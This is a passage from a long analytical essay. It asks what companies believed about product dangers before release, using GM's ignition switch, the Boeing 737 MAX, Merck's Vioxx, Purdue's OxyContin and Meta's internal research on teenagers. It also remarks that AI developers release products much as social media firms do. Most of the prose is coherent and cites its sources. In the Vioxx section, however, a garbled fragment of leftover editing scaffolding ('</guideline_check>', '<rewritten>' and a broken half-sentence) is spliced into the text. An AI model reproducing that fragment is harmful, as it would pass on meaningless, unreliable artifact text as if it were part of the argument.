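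GM's lawyers also had some of the information. One group handled safety and another handled lawsuits, and members of both sat on the committees that decided whether to settle claims, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers. By 2011, outside lawyers had warned GM that it might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem alone so long. In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart an old and a new switch and found the difference, but GM took ten more months to begin the recall.

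It is hard to say whose belief GM's conduct reflected during most of those years. Valukas wrote that the switch went through an "astonishing number of committees" but that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable", as quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Some American courts have added up what a company's employees know and attributed the total to the company. This can help assign blame, but it does not produce a belief that anybody held. Some people at GM knew that the key slipped, others knew that the airbags depended on the key's position, and for years nobody concluded that drivers could crash without working airbags.

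Warnings can also fail to reach executives. If warnings have to pass through four layers of management and each layer passes on seven in ten, only about 24% reach the top. Executives at such a company may believe a product is safe, so its release is decent evidence of what they think but poor evidence of what their engineers know.

GM's habits made such losses more likely. One memo told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety" in reports. Managers used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. In the "GM salute", they folded their arms and pointed at other people to show that the responsibility lay with someone else. Viscusi suspects that GM became so guarded because juries had punished carmakers for their written risk analyses, but he concedes that nobody has established the connection. If managers arrange not to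 hear about dangers, their confidence in a product is weak evidence that it is safe.

People disagree about whether GM also made a calculated trade-off. DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* reports that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. But Barra testified that in 2007 GM had estimated the cost of a recall at $100 million, and Viscusi infers that the company at least implicitly decided a recall was not worth that much. Valukas attributes the focus on cost to the engineers' failure to see that they were dealing with a safety defect. The Center for Auto Safety rejected this account in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014). It said Valukas's report omitted material showing that GM's top management considered stalling a safety defect, and called the report in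 effect "a corporate defense against criminal charges". Both sides agree that engineers knew about the stalls, but they disagree about how dangerous the engineers' superiors thought a stall was.

The last two years are clearer because GM made formal admissions about them in September 2015, when it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps to certain terms. According to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, GM admitted that it had failed to tell NHTSA and the public about a potentially lethal defect from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014. During that time, GM's dealers kept selling used cars with the switch under a company program that certified the cars' condition.

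Counts of the deaths differ. GM at first acknowledged 13, and 15 by the time of the agreement, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015 and 124 by the time it finished. GM dismissed 15 employees, but prosecutors charged none of them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

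Boeing decided to build the 737 MAX in response to Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more fuel-efficient engines. The following summer, Boeing learned that American Airlines, a loyal customer, was about to order Airbus planes in large numbers. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but chose to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because this was faster and cheaper. Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the new plane without simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required it.

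The Boeing 737 MAX's new engines changed how the plane handled in some steep maneuvers, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

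Some people at Boeing saw signs of danger before the first 737 MAX crash. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, factory manager Ed Pierson wrote to the head of the 737 program that production pressure was making him hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Pierson was worried about exhausted workers and faulty assembly, so his letter is evidence of alarm inside the company but not of knowledge about MCAS.

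Boeing kept much of this from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, employees discussed how to describe MCAS, because presenting it as a new function might mean more certification work and training. In March 2016, Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The agency agreed, believing that the software would operate only in rare high-speed conditions. Boeing had by then extended MCAS to low speeds as well. Forkner discovered this in a simulator that November and told a colleague in a message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither man told the FAA about the change. The FAA removed MCAS from its report on pilot training, and many airline pilots first heard of the software after the Lion Air crash.

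The House committee and the Justice Department blamed different people for the concealment. The committee described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and attributed many of the shortcuts to pressure from competition with Airbus. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. It based the charge on deception by two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. Boeing admitted the deception and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of the pilots, Forkner, of fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the change and that the company was scapegoating him. On the Justice Department's account, the executives who released the plane may have known as little about MCAS as the FAA did.

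The criminal case against Boeing has ended without a conviction. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. The Justice Department then negotiated a deal that required no plea but committed Boeing to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. O'Connor criticized this deal too, but dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request. Relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court.

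### Does hindsight create the guilty knowledge?

Engineers raise concerns about every vehicle, and most of these concerns turn out not to matter. Someone who searches a company's files after a disaster knows which warning to look for and can easily forget that it was one of many at the time. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked volunteers to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who decided without knowing what would happen, 24% thought it should, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent not to.

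Juries in product cases have the same difficulty. Viscusi quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who observed in an escalator case that the injured passenger appears in court as "a person, not a probability". In a case about fuel tanks on GM pickup trucks, jurors learned that the engineer Edward Ivey had estimated in 1973 that preventing all deaths from fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car to GM. Several said afterward that the company "knew". The jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, although the trucks had 1.51 deaths per 10,000 crashes and comparable Ford trucks had 1.45. An appeals court later threw out the award. Ivey had also written that a human life was "really beyond value" and that no car with flammable fuel could be safe in every accident.

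Outsiders can reduce hindsight bias by relying on what people wrote or did before the harm and comparing it with the standards of the time. The Pinto's failed crash tests then look less damning, since any fuel tank will rupture at some speed and no federal standard for rear impacts applied until the 1977 models. But NHTSA had already proposed a test at 20 miles per hour, and a 1970 Ford report identified the Pinto as the car line that would have the most difficulty complying. Ford's executives had enough information at the time to know that the car was weak in rear-end crashes, although hindsight may lead outsiders to overestimate how many deaths they expected.

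The objection is strongest for GM's early years. Viscusi calculates that a recall in 2007 would have been worthwhile, because 13 deaths at $9.1 million each come to $118 million, more than the recall's $100 million cost. He acknowledges that this relies on deaths that became known later. An engineer who thought in 2005 that a stall was merely inconvenient had no reason to do that calculation, and reading his memos as evidence of guilty knowledge assumes he knew things he didn't. But GM has admitted that by the spring of 2012 it knew enough that it should have told the regulator.

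Boeing's engineers could argue that one slow response in a simulator did not prove that airline pilots would fail, and that a four-second reaction time was a standard assumption. Stronger evidence comes from December 2018, between the two crashes, when the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and Boeing kept delivering planes. This shows, without relying on hindsight, that a regulator as well as a company may keep a product in use while believing it is dangerous.

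The Boeing employees also chose what to withhold before anyone had died, so hindsight did not influence their decision. Their concealment is good evidence that they expected the FAA to ask for more training if it knew the truth, but weaker evidence that they expected a crash. Someone who considered the plane safe and simulator training an expensive formality would have had the same reason to keep quiet.

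## Medicines sold despite warning signs

A drug company must persuade a regulator that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it. Evidence of danger also tends to be less clear for a medicine than for a car. A fuel tank that splits in a crash test has plainly failed, but heart attacks caused by a medicine are hard to distinguish from the many that would have happened anyway, and the company's own scientists may disagree about whether the medicine causes any. A company with billions of dollars in sales at stake has good reason to prefer the interpretation that lets it keep selling.

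### The heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

The American drugmaker Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from May 1999 to September 2004. Doctors prescribed it to more than 80 million patients (Kravitz 2006, *Author's Reply*). Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation. Blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, but it also makes blood less likely to clot. Vioxx blocked only COX-2, so Merck hoped it would spare the stomach. This would have been a benefit, since by one estimate the older drugs' effects on the stomach and gut killed 16,500 Americans a year.

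Merck sponsored a trial called VIGOR to test this. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx (rofecoxib) or naproxen. The Vioxx group took twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and the naproxen group took a standard dose. The researchers excluded anyone who needed aspirin or had recently had a heart attack, and followed patients for a median of nine months.

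| | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and similar events, per 100 patients per year | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| The most serious of these, per 100 patients per year | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Patients who had a heart attack | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Patients who died of cardiovascular causes | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Patients who died of any cause | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The percentages for heart attacks come to 17 patients on Vioxx and four on naproxen. Berman's strongly critical *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021) points out that the article made this difference hard to notice. The article gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but gave the heart attack results as the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which was 0.2. Few readers would have seen at once that heart attacks were four or five times as common on Vioxx.

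The article also left out three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which would have raised the ratio from 4.25 to 5. The journal's editors complained in 2005 that at least two authors had known about them. Thomas Schnitzer, an author from outside Merck, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* that the outside investigators learned of the extra cases only six months after publication. He added that they arguably had no need to know, because the cases fell outside the predefined study.

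### The claim that naproxen protected the heart

VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck said that naproxen had protected the patients who took it and that Vioxx had not affected the heart.

The idea had some basis. Aspirin, which also blocks COX-1, prevents heart attacks. Bombardier and colleagues say they had independent committees assess cardiovascular events during the trial because they thought drugs like naproxen might reduce them. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about 13 of the 17 heart attacks that would otherwise have occurred, or three-quarters of them. In trials that Berman cites, aspirin prevented 30%. Because the naproxen group had only four heart attacks, an effect as small as aspirin's was just inside the trial's margin of error. So Merck's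 explanation was possible, but only if naproxen was far better than aspirin at preventing heart attacks or chance accounted for much of the difference.

Merck emails released in lawsuits show that its scientists had worried for years about Vioxx's cardiovascular risks. In 1997, Briggs Morrison wrote that if a trial kept patients off aspirin, those on Vioxx would have more blood clots, which would "kill the drug". Alise Reicin, later an author of the VIGOR trial, suggested excluding patients at high risk of heart disease so that a difference "would not be evident". When VIGOR's results arrived in March 2000, Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's laboratories, wrote that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and were "mechanism based as we worried it was". Four days later, Reicin sent him the only study she could find on whether a painkiller like naproxen, the comparison drug in VIGOR,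 protected the heart, but it was about flurbiprofen.

Merck's theory was that Vioxx did no harm, and that patients taking it had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen only because naproxen prevents clots. Berman concludes that Merck promoted this theory without believing it. The emails up to March 2000 do not quite show that, because they are also consistent with the theory. The emails from 2001 are harder for Merck to explain. In January, Scolnick told the chief executive, partly in capital letters, that it was impossible to prove that naproxen's benefit accounted for the whole difference. In August, Morrison described the company's analysis of its data as "wishful thinking". Merck had meanwhile issued a press release saying that it "confirms favorable cardiovascular safety profile of Vioxx".

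The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, had the full VIGOR data by then. One of its reviewers noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's hypothesis. An FDA advisory committee met in February 2001 and recommended that the label mention the heart risk, but nobody on it proposed withdrawing Vioxx. Merck then resisted the FDA's wording, and the final label listed the heart findings below the stomach findings. The FDA was relying on a trial that could not show whether Vioxx harmed the heart, and it did not order one that could, so its approval was less reassuring than a patient could reasonably have thought.

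Merck had some placebo-controlled data from trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease. Its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) cites interim results from September 2000 as evidence that Vioxx did not promote clotting. But by one analysis of the same research program, 34 of 1,069 patients on Vioxx died, compared with 12 of 1,078 on placebo. Merck did not give the FDA this analysis promptly. In July 2001 it sent figures counted differently, which showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. These were deaths from all causes, so they did not prove that Vioxx harmed the heart, but a regulator weighing the drug's safety would have wanted the first analysis.

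### Withdrawal and settlement

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. According to Karha and Topol, it enrolled about 2,600 people with no history of cardiovascular disease, assigned to take either 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day, half the VIGOR dose, or a placebo for three years. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. Merck's explanation of VIGOR could not account for this difference, because a placebo cannot protect the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004.

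Merck could have measured the drug's risk to the heart sooner. In 2000 it discussed a trial designed to do so but did not pursue it. Berman quotes Merck's view that there was no "compelling marketing need" for one and that the "implied message is not favorable". *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the drug's toll in the United States at about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks and 10,000 deaths.

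Merck at first fought every Vioxx lawsuit individually and usually won. Chemistry World's *The name Vioxx has become synonymous with disaster in the pharmaceutical industry* reports that Merck won four of five federal trials and seven of 11 state trials. In November 2007, Merck agreed to settle for $4.85 billion. That was less than two years of Vioxx sales, at about $2.5 billion a year, but it excludes legal costs and the fall in Merck's share price. The settlement is weak evidence of what Merck believed in 2000, because a company facing thousands of lawsuits may pay to end them even if it expects to win most.

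### Concealment or motivated reasoning?

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to accept welcome evidence quickly and demand much stronger proof of anything unwelcome. People who do it usually don't notice that they are applying two standards, and they are not lying. The VIGOR trial made motivated reasoning easy for Merck's managers because it left two explanations open, one of which would preserve a very profitable drug.

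Merck denies that it did anything wrong. Heinley (2006), writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of impropriety "simply false". Merck's board hired a former federal judge, John Martin, to investigate. Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006) reports that his 1,700-page report cost $21 million and found that "management acted with integrity" given what it knew at the time. William Bowen, the director who led the review, said the report contained no evidence that senior people had knowingly put patients at risk in ways they shouldn't have, which he considered the main question. Jay Gould, an outside lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times in *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* that nobody should be surprised, since lawyers are "not paid to be impartial". Even if Martin was right, his finding is compatible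 with motivated reasoning, because managers who had talked themselves into believing that Vioxx was harmless would not have knowingly endangered anyone.

" text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The APPROVe trial is the best evidence that they were sincere. A company convinced that Vioxx caused heart attacks would have been foolish to compare it with a placebo for three years, because the trial was likely to expose the problem. Scolnick's testimony also suggests that he was conflicted. He had worried about the heart risk years before the withdrawal, but was also upset that the FDA was pressing for warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005).

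But sincere confidence does not explain why Merck left out three heart attacks, held back the analysis of the Alzheimer's deaths or worried about the message a heart trial would send. Merck's managers may well have persuaded themselves that Vioxx did not cause heart attacks. They also knew they couldn't prove it, because Scolnick had told the chief executive so in writing. They still gave doctors and patients a much more confident account, which suggests concealment.

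Motivated reasoning complicates any inference from a company's decision to sell. In the bound p < B/L, the managers' estimate of the risk (p) is assumed to be independent of what they stand to gain (B). If a large gain makes managers see less risk, they are most likely to underestimate the dangers of the most profitable products. Their confidence may then be sincere but poor evidence that the product is safe. A stronger signal, such as a promise to pay for any harm a drug does, has the same weakness, since managers who have persuaded themselves that the drug is harmless might make that promise sincerely.

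### OxyContin and the owners' money

Knauth (2026) reports that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, owned by members of the Sackler family, has twice pleaded guilty to federal charges over how it marketed the drug. In the 2007 case, an affiliated company admitted that employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers, with the intent to defraud or mislead. In 2020, Purdue admitted that for about a decade after the first plea it kept marketing opioids to more than 100 doctors and other providers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting them to illegal use. During that time, it told the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective program against diversion.

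These admissions are better evidence of knowledge than Merck's emails. Even if Purdue's managers believed that OxyContin was safe for patients who took it as directed, and blamed the deaths on people who misused it, that would not have justified marketing to prescribers they suspected of supplying the misusers. The FDA's approval was no safeguard here either. OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) reports that the judge who sentenced Purdue in April 2026 criticized the government for approving OxyContin and for missing signs of abuse.

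By the time Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, it had paid its owners, the Sackler family, more than $10 billion over about a decade, around half of which the family said went to taxes (Sherman, 2024). Victims could no longer collect that money from Purdue and would have to pursue the family for it. Wolf, in *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*, puts the claims against the company at more than $40 trillion. That is the total claimants asked for, not what courts would have awarded, but even a small fraction of it would have exceeded what Purdue could pay.

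The withdrawals are weak evidence of what the Sacklers believed. Owners who expect ruinous verdicts have a reason to take money out of a company, but so do owners who want their profits. The withdrawals also made Purdue's continued sales less informative about its beliefs on safety, because each billion dollars withdrawn reduced the most that Purdue could lose in court and raised the level of risk at which selling still made financial sense.

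In June 2024, the Supreme Court rejected an earlier settlement that would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. In November 2025, a bankruptcy judge approved a new $7.4 billion plan that lets creditors decline to release the family from legal claims. The Sacklers are to pay at least $6.5 billion of the total, according to ABC News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers*, and up to $7 billion over 15 years. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) lists a first installment of $1.5 billion from the family and about $900 million from Purdue. About $850 million of the settlement is for individual victims.

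The plan took effect on May 1, 2026, and a nonprofit called Knoa Pharma replaced Purdue. If the family's account of its taxes is right, it kept about $5 billion of the money it withdrew and will pay back more than that, but it has years to earn returns on the unpaid balance. Collecting the money has required further litigation. In October 2026, a judge refused to let Richard Sackler, who once ran Purdue, stop the sale of his Connecticut mansion to help fund the settlement (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*). The judge in the criminal case said that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence", and none of the owners is going to prison.

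### How often approved drugs turn out to be dangerous

Famous cases like Vioxx and OxyContin don't show how often safety problems emerge after a drug is approved. Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured this in a 2017 study in JAMA, which followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. HealthDay (2017) reports that 32% of the drugs, or about 71, had at least one safety event after approval. The 123 events included three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 safety communications from the FDA. The study doesn't cover Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999.

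Trials before approval can miss serious side effects, so this finding does not mean that a third of drug companies were hiding something. Most of the main trials behind an approval enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A trial that gives a drug to 1,000 people has about a 60% chance of recording no cases of a side effect that affects one patient in 2,000, yet about 500 of a million later users would suffer it. A side effect is also hard to detect when it is already a common illness. At the rates seen in VIGOR, a trial with 500 patients on each drug would have produced about two heart attacks on Vioxx and one or none on naproxen, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

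Downing and colleagues did not investigate what the companies knew, so their figures don't show how many of the events involved dangers that a company knew about and hid. But events were more frequent among drugs that received accelerated approval, according to Pharmacy Times. The FDA can grant that approval on less complete evidence, so one would expect this pattern if most of the dangers were unknown at approval. For most of these drugs, the company probably believed what it told the regulator and learned about the danger when everyone else did.

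### What trials add to a sale

A company's decision to sell a drug depends on its managers' beliefs and incentives, while the result of a well-run trial depends mostly on the drug. The APPROVe trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx, although Merck had strong reason to hope it wouldn't. Because managers must run a mandatory trial, running it reveals little about their beliefs, but the result gives outsiders evidence about the drug's danger.

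A legal requirement to test also removes one of the reasons Merck had for avoiding a heart trial. A company that chooses to test for a danger may seem to be admitting that it is worried, but customers can't take the test as a sign of doubt when every maker of a similar drug has to run it.

Companies can still choose which results to publish. An early trial of a type of drug for irregular heartbeats found nine deaths on the drug and one on placebo, but nobody published it. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates that these drugs killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. Trial registration is meant to prevent such omissions by having companies record a trial's existence, planned length and main measurements in a public database before the results are in, so that outsiders can notice if something is missing. US law has required this for most drug trials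 since 2007. Registration would have helped with Celebrex, a rival to Vioxx. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an article that reported fewer ulcers after six months on Celebrex, although its authors already had 12-month results that showed no advantage.

Registration would have helped less with Vioxx, because the VIGOR trial was designed mainly to measure stomach damage and its plan did not call for a separate analysis of heart attacks. A public record of that plan would not have obliged Merck to report every heart attack. Outsiders also needed the trial data. In 2002, two years before Merck stopped selling Vioxx, an analysis that used unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports found a significant increase in serious clotting events among patients taking the drug.

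## Social media companies and their own research on harm

Unlike a drug company, a social media company can change its product for billions of people overnight without a regulator's approval. It also holds most of the data that would show whether a change hurt its users. AI developers release software in much the same way, so social media is a closer precedent for them than cars or medicines. The fullest record comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021. A former employee leaked its research on teenagers, and plaintiffs later obtained much more.

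### What Meta's researchers found

In September 2021, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a leaked 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another presentation, 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 13% of British ones, traced those thoughts to Instagram. Top executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited it. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. Two months later, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".

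Both of the best-known figures describe far fewer people than they seem to. For the first, staff surveyed Instagram users in six countries and asked each about six problems picked at random from a list of 22. Anyone who had experienced a problem in the past 30 days could then be asked whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. Facebook pointed out in annotations published after the leak that fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered the questions about body image. So the slide's "one in three teen girls" meant about one in three of the girls who already had a body image problem. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points.

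The suicide figures came from a survey of 2,605 teenagers in the United States and Britain. The teenagers ticked which of 12 feelings, including wanting to kill themselves, they had experienced in the past month, then said whether each one had started on Instagram. Facebook stated in its annotations that only 16 respondents, or about 0.6%, reported suicidal thoughts that had started there. The percentages on the slide were much higher because they covered only teenagers who said at least one of the feelings had started on Instagram.

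Meta's head of research set out the company's reply in full. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, argued that the newspaper had reported only part of the findings and that the research could not show what Instagram caused. Girls with a given problem had usually said that Instagram made it better more often than worse:

| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
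|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | about 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32% |

Some independent researchers also thought the leaked studies were weak evidence of harm. In NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021), the psychologist Candice Odgers said that most teenagers will say social media harms them if asked, but studies using objective measures find little or no connection. This criticism applies equally to Meta's reassuring figures, since a girl's judgment that Instagram made her less lonely is no more reliable than her judgment that it made her body image worse.

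### What the executives could have believed

The surveys are better evidence of what Meta's staff believed than of what Instagram did to teenagers. The researchers made a causal claim when they wrote "we make", and some resented the annotations. One said under oath that the company had made it sound "like I was just guessing". Her testimony appears in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. Lawyers chose its quotations to persuade a judge, and Meta calls them cherry-picked.

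The brief also describes larger studies that the leak had not made famous. In 2018, Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use". Its researchers used this term for people who, very often or all the time, felt guilty about their use or unable to control it and also found that it damaged their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. They estimated that 3.1% of users had severe cases and 55% had mild ones, and the results went to Zuckerberg. Meta then published 3.1% as an upper bound on problematic use of any kind. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries put the figure at 12.5%, which Meta did not publish.

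Zuckerberg may still have doubted that his products were harmful overall. According to Wells and colleagues, he told the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that the research was contradictory and did not clearly show that social media caused harm. But a product can be harmless on average and still hurt many people. About 22 million American teenagers used Instagram every day in 2021. If it seriously harmed 1% of them and slightly helped the rest, the average effect could be positive even though 220,000 teenagers would be worse off. An executive who knew this could truthfully tell Congress about the benefits. When asked about the 3.1% in a deposition, Zuckerberg agreed that 3% of billions of people is "a lot of people".

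A company can mislead with accurate numbers. Meta reported publicly that at most 0.05% of views were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm, while 6.7% of the people in a very large internal survey said they had seen such material in the past week. Both figures could be right, because the first counts views and the second counts people. Someone who looks at 140 posts in a week, each with a 0.05% chance of breaking the rules, has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one that does. The school districts' brief treats the gap as evidence of deception, but this difference in what was counted could explain it. Still, the figure Meta published was less useful to parents than the survey figure.

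### How Section 230 lowered the cost of release

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A girl who developed an eating disorder after seeing posts about extreme dieting could sue the people who wrote them, but usually not the platform that recommended them to her. Judges often dismissed suits against platforms before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so outsiders lost one of their main ways of finding out what managers believed.

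Section 230 also made the decision to release a product much less informative. In the earlier example, a company with $1 billion to gain and $20 billion to lose released its product at any risk below 5%. If Section 230 blocked 95% of the claims by value, the possible loss would fall to $1 billion, and the release would be profitable at any risk below 100%. While platforms could count on that protection, Meta's decision to release a new Instagram feature showed that it expected to profit but revealed almost nothing about whether it thought the feature was safe.

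Meta also had little reason to fear losing customers, because advertisers pay for Instagram and the teenagers it troubled often kept using it. Many told Meta's researchers that they wanted to spend less time on the app but lacked the self-control.

Meta could protect its reputation without making its product safer. After teenagers told the company that seeing how many "likes" a post received made them anxious, it tested hiding the counts in a pilot named Project Daisy, which found no change in well-being. Meta still introduced the feature as an option in May 2021, after executives argued that the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. Mosseri publicly acknowledged that hiding the counts had not changed how people felt very much. A company that cared only about its image would also have released the feature, so the release was weak evidence of concern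 for teenagers.

Plaintiffs have since avoided Section 230 by suing over the companies' own conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The school districts accept that Meta may publish what it likes, but argue that it must warn people about risks it knows of and not lie about them. Plaintiffs have brought similar claims over chatbots.

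### The 2026 verdicts

On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook, as reported in MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70%.

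The New Mexico verdict is better evidence than the Los Angeles one of a gap between what Meta believed and what it told the public. New Mexico's consumer law applies to misleading statements that a company makes knowingly, and the jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the harm its apps did to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The Los Angeles jurors could find Meta and YouTube negligent without deciding what their managers believed, because negligence also covers dangers that a company should have known about.

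Meta has mainly argued in these cases that nobody has shown its products cause the harm. The New Mexico jury watched a recorded deposition in which Zuckerberg played down his own researchers' findings. When asked about filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery, he said he had not found the examples people gave him to be clear evidence of harm (Fortune (2026)). The companies have responded to the school districts by pointing to other causes of students' troubles, such as poverty, racism and community violence. Meta also notes on its website that the share of American teenagers with major depression fell from about 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. A national trend has many causes, so neither this decline nor the earlier rise in teenage depression shows whether Instagram causes harm.

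The defense works better in some kinds of cases than in others. Under California law, a company's negligence need only be a substantial factor in the harm, so jurors can find the company liable even if they accept that the plaintiff had other troubles. New Mexico sought penalties for deception, so it did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular teenager ill.

Meta and YouTube appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)), after the trial judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). In New Mexico, a judge added $567 million in August and ordered Meta to take measures to protect children. Other cases are at or near trial. In a suit by state attorneys general, a federal judge refused to rule for Meta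 without a trial (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*). The largest penalty so far, a $25 billion fine that Meta was facing in New Mexico in October, was for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, not for harming teenagers' mental health (PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026)).

Meta's share of the Los Angeles award is $4.2 million. In 2021, its revenue was about $118 billion, or $4.2 million about every 19 minutes. One verdict of that size would not change any decision about a product. The two New Mexico awards over child safety are a greater threat. They total $942 million in a state of about 2.1 million people, and if every state won as much per resident, Meta would owe about $150 billion. In 2019, Instagram's managers had little reason to expect losses on that scale. If the awards survive appeal, a decision to keep a risky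 feature will be stronger evidence of what managers believe than it was in 2019.

### The incentive not to investigate

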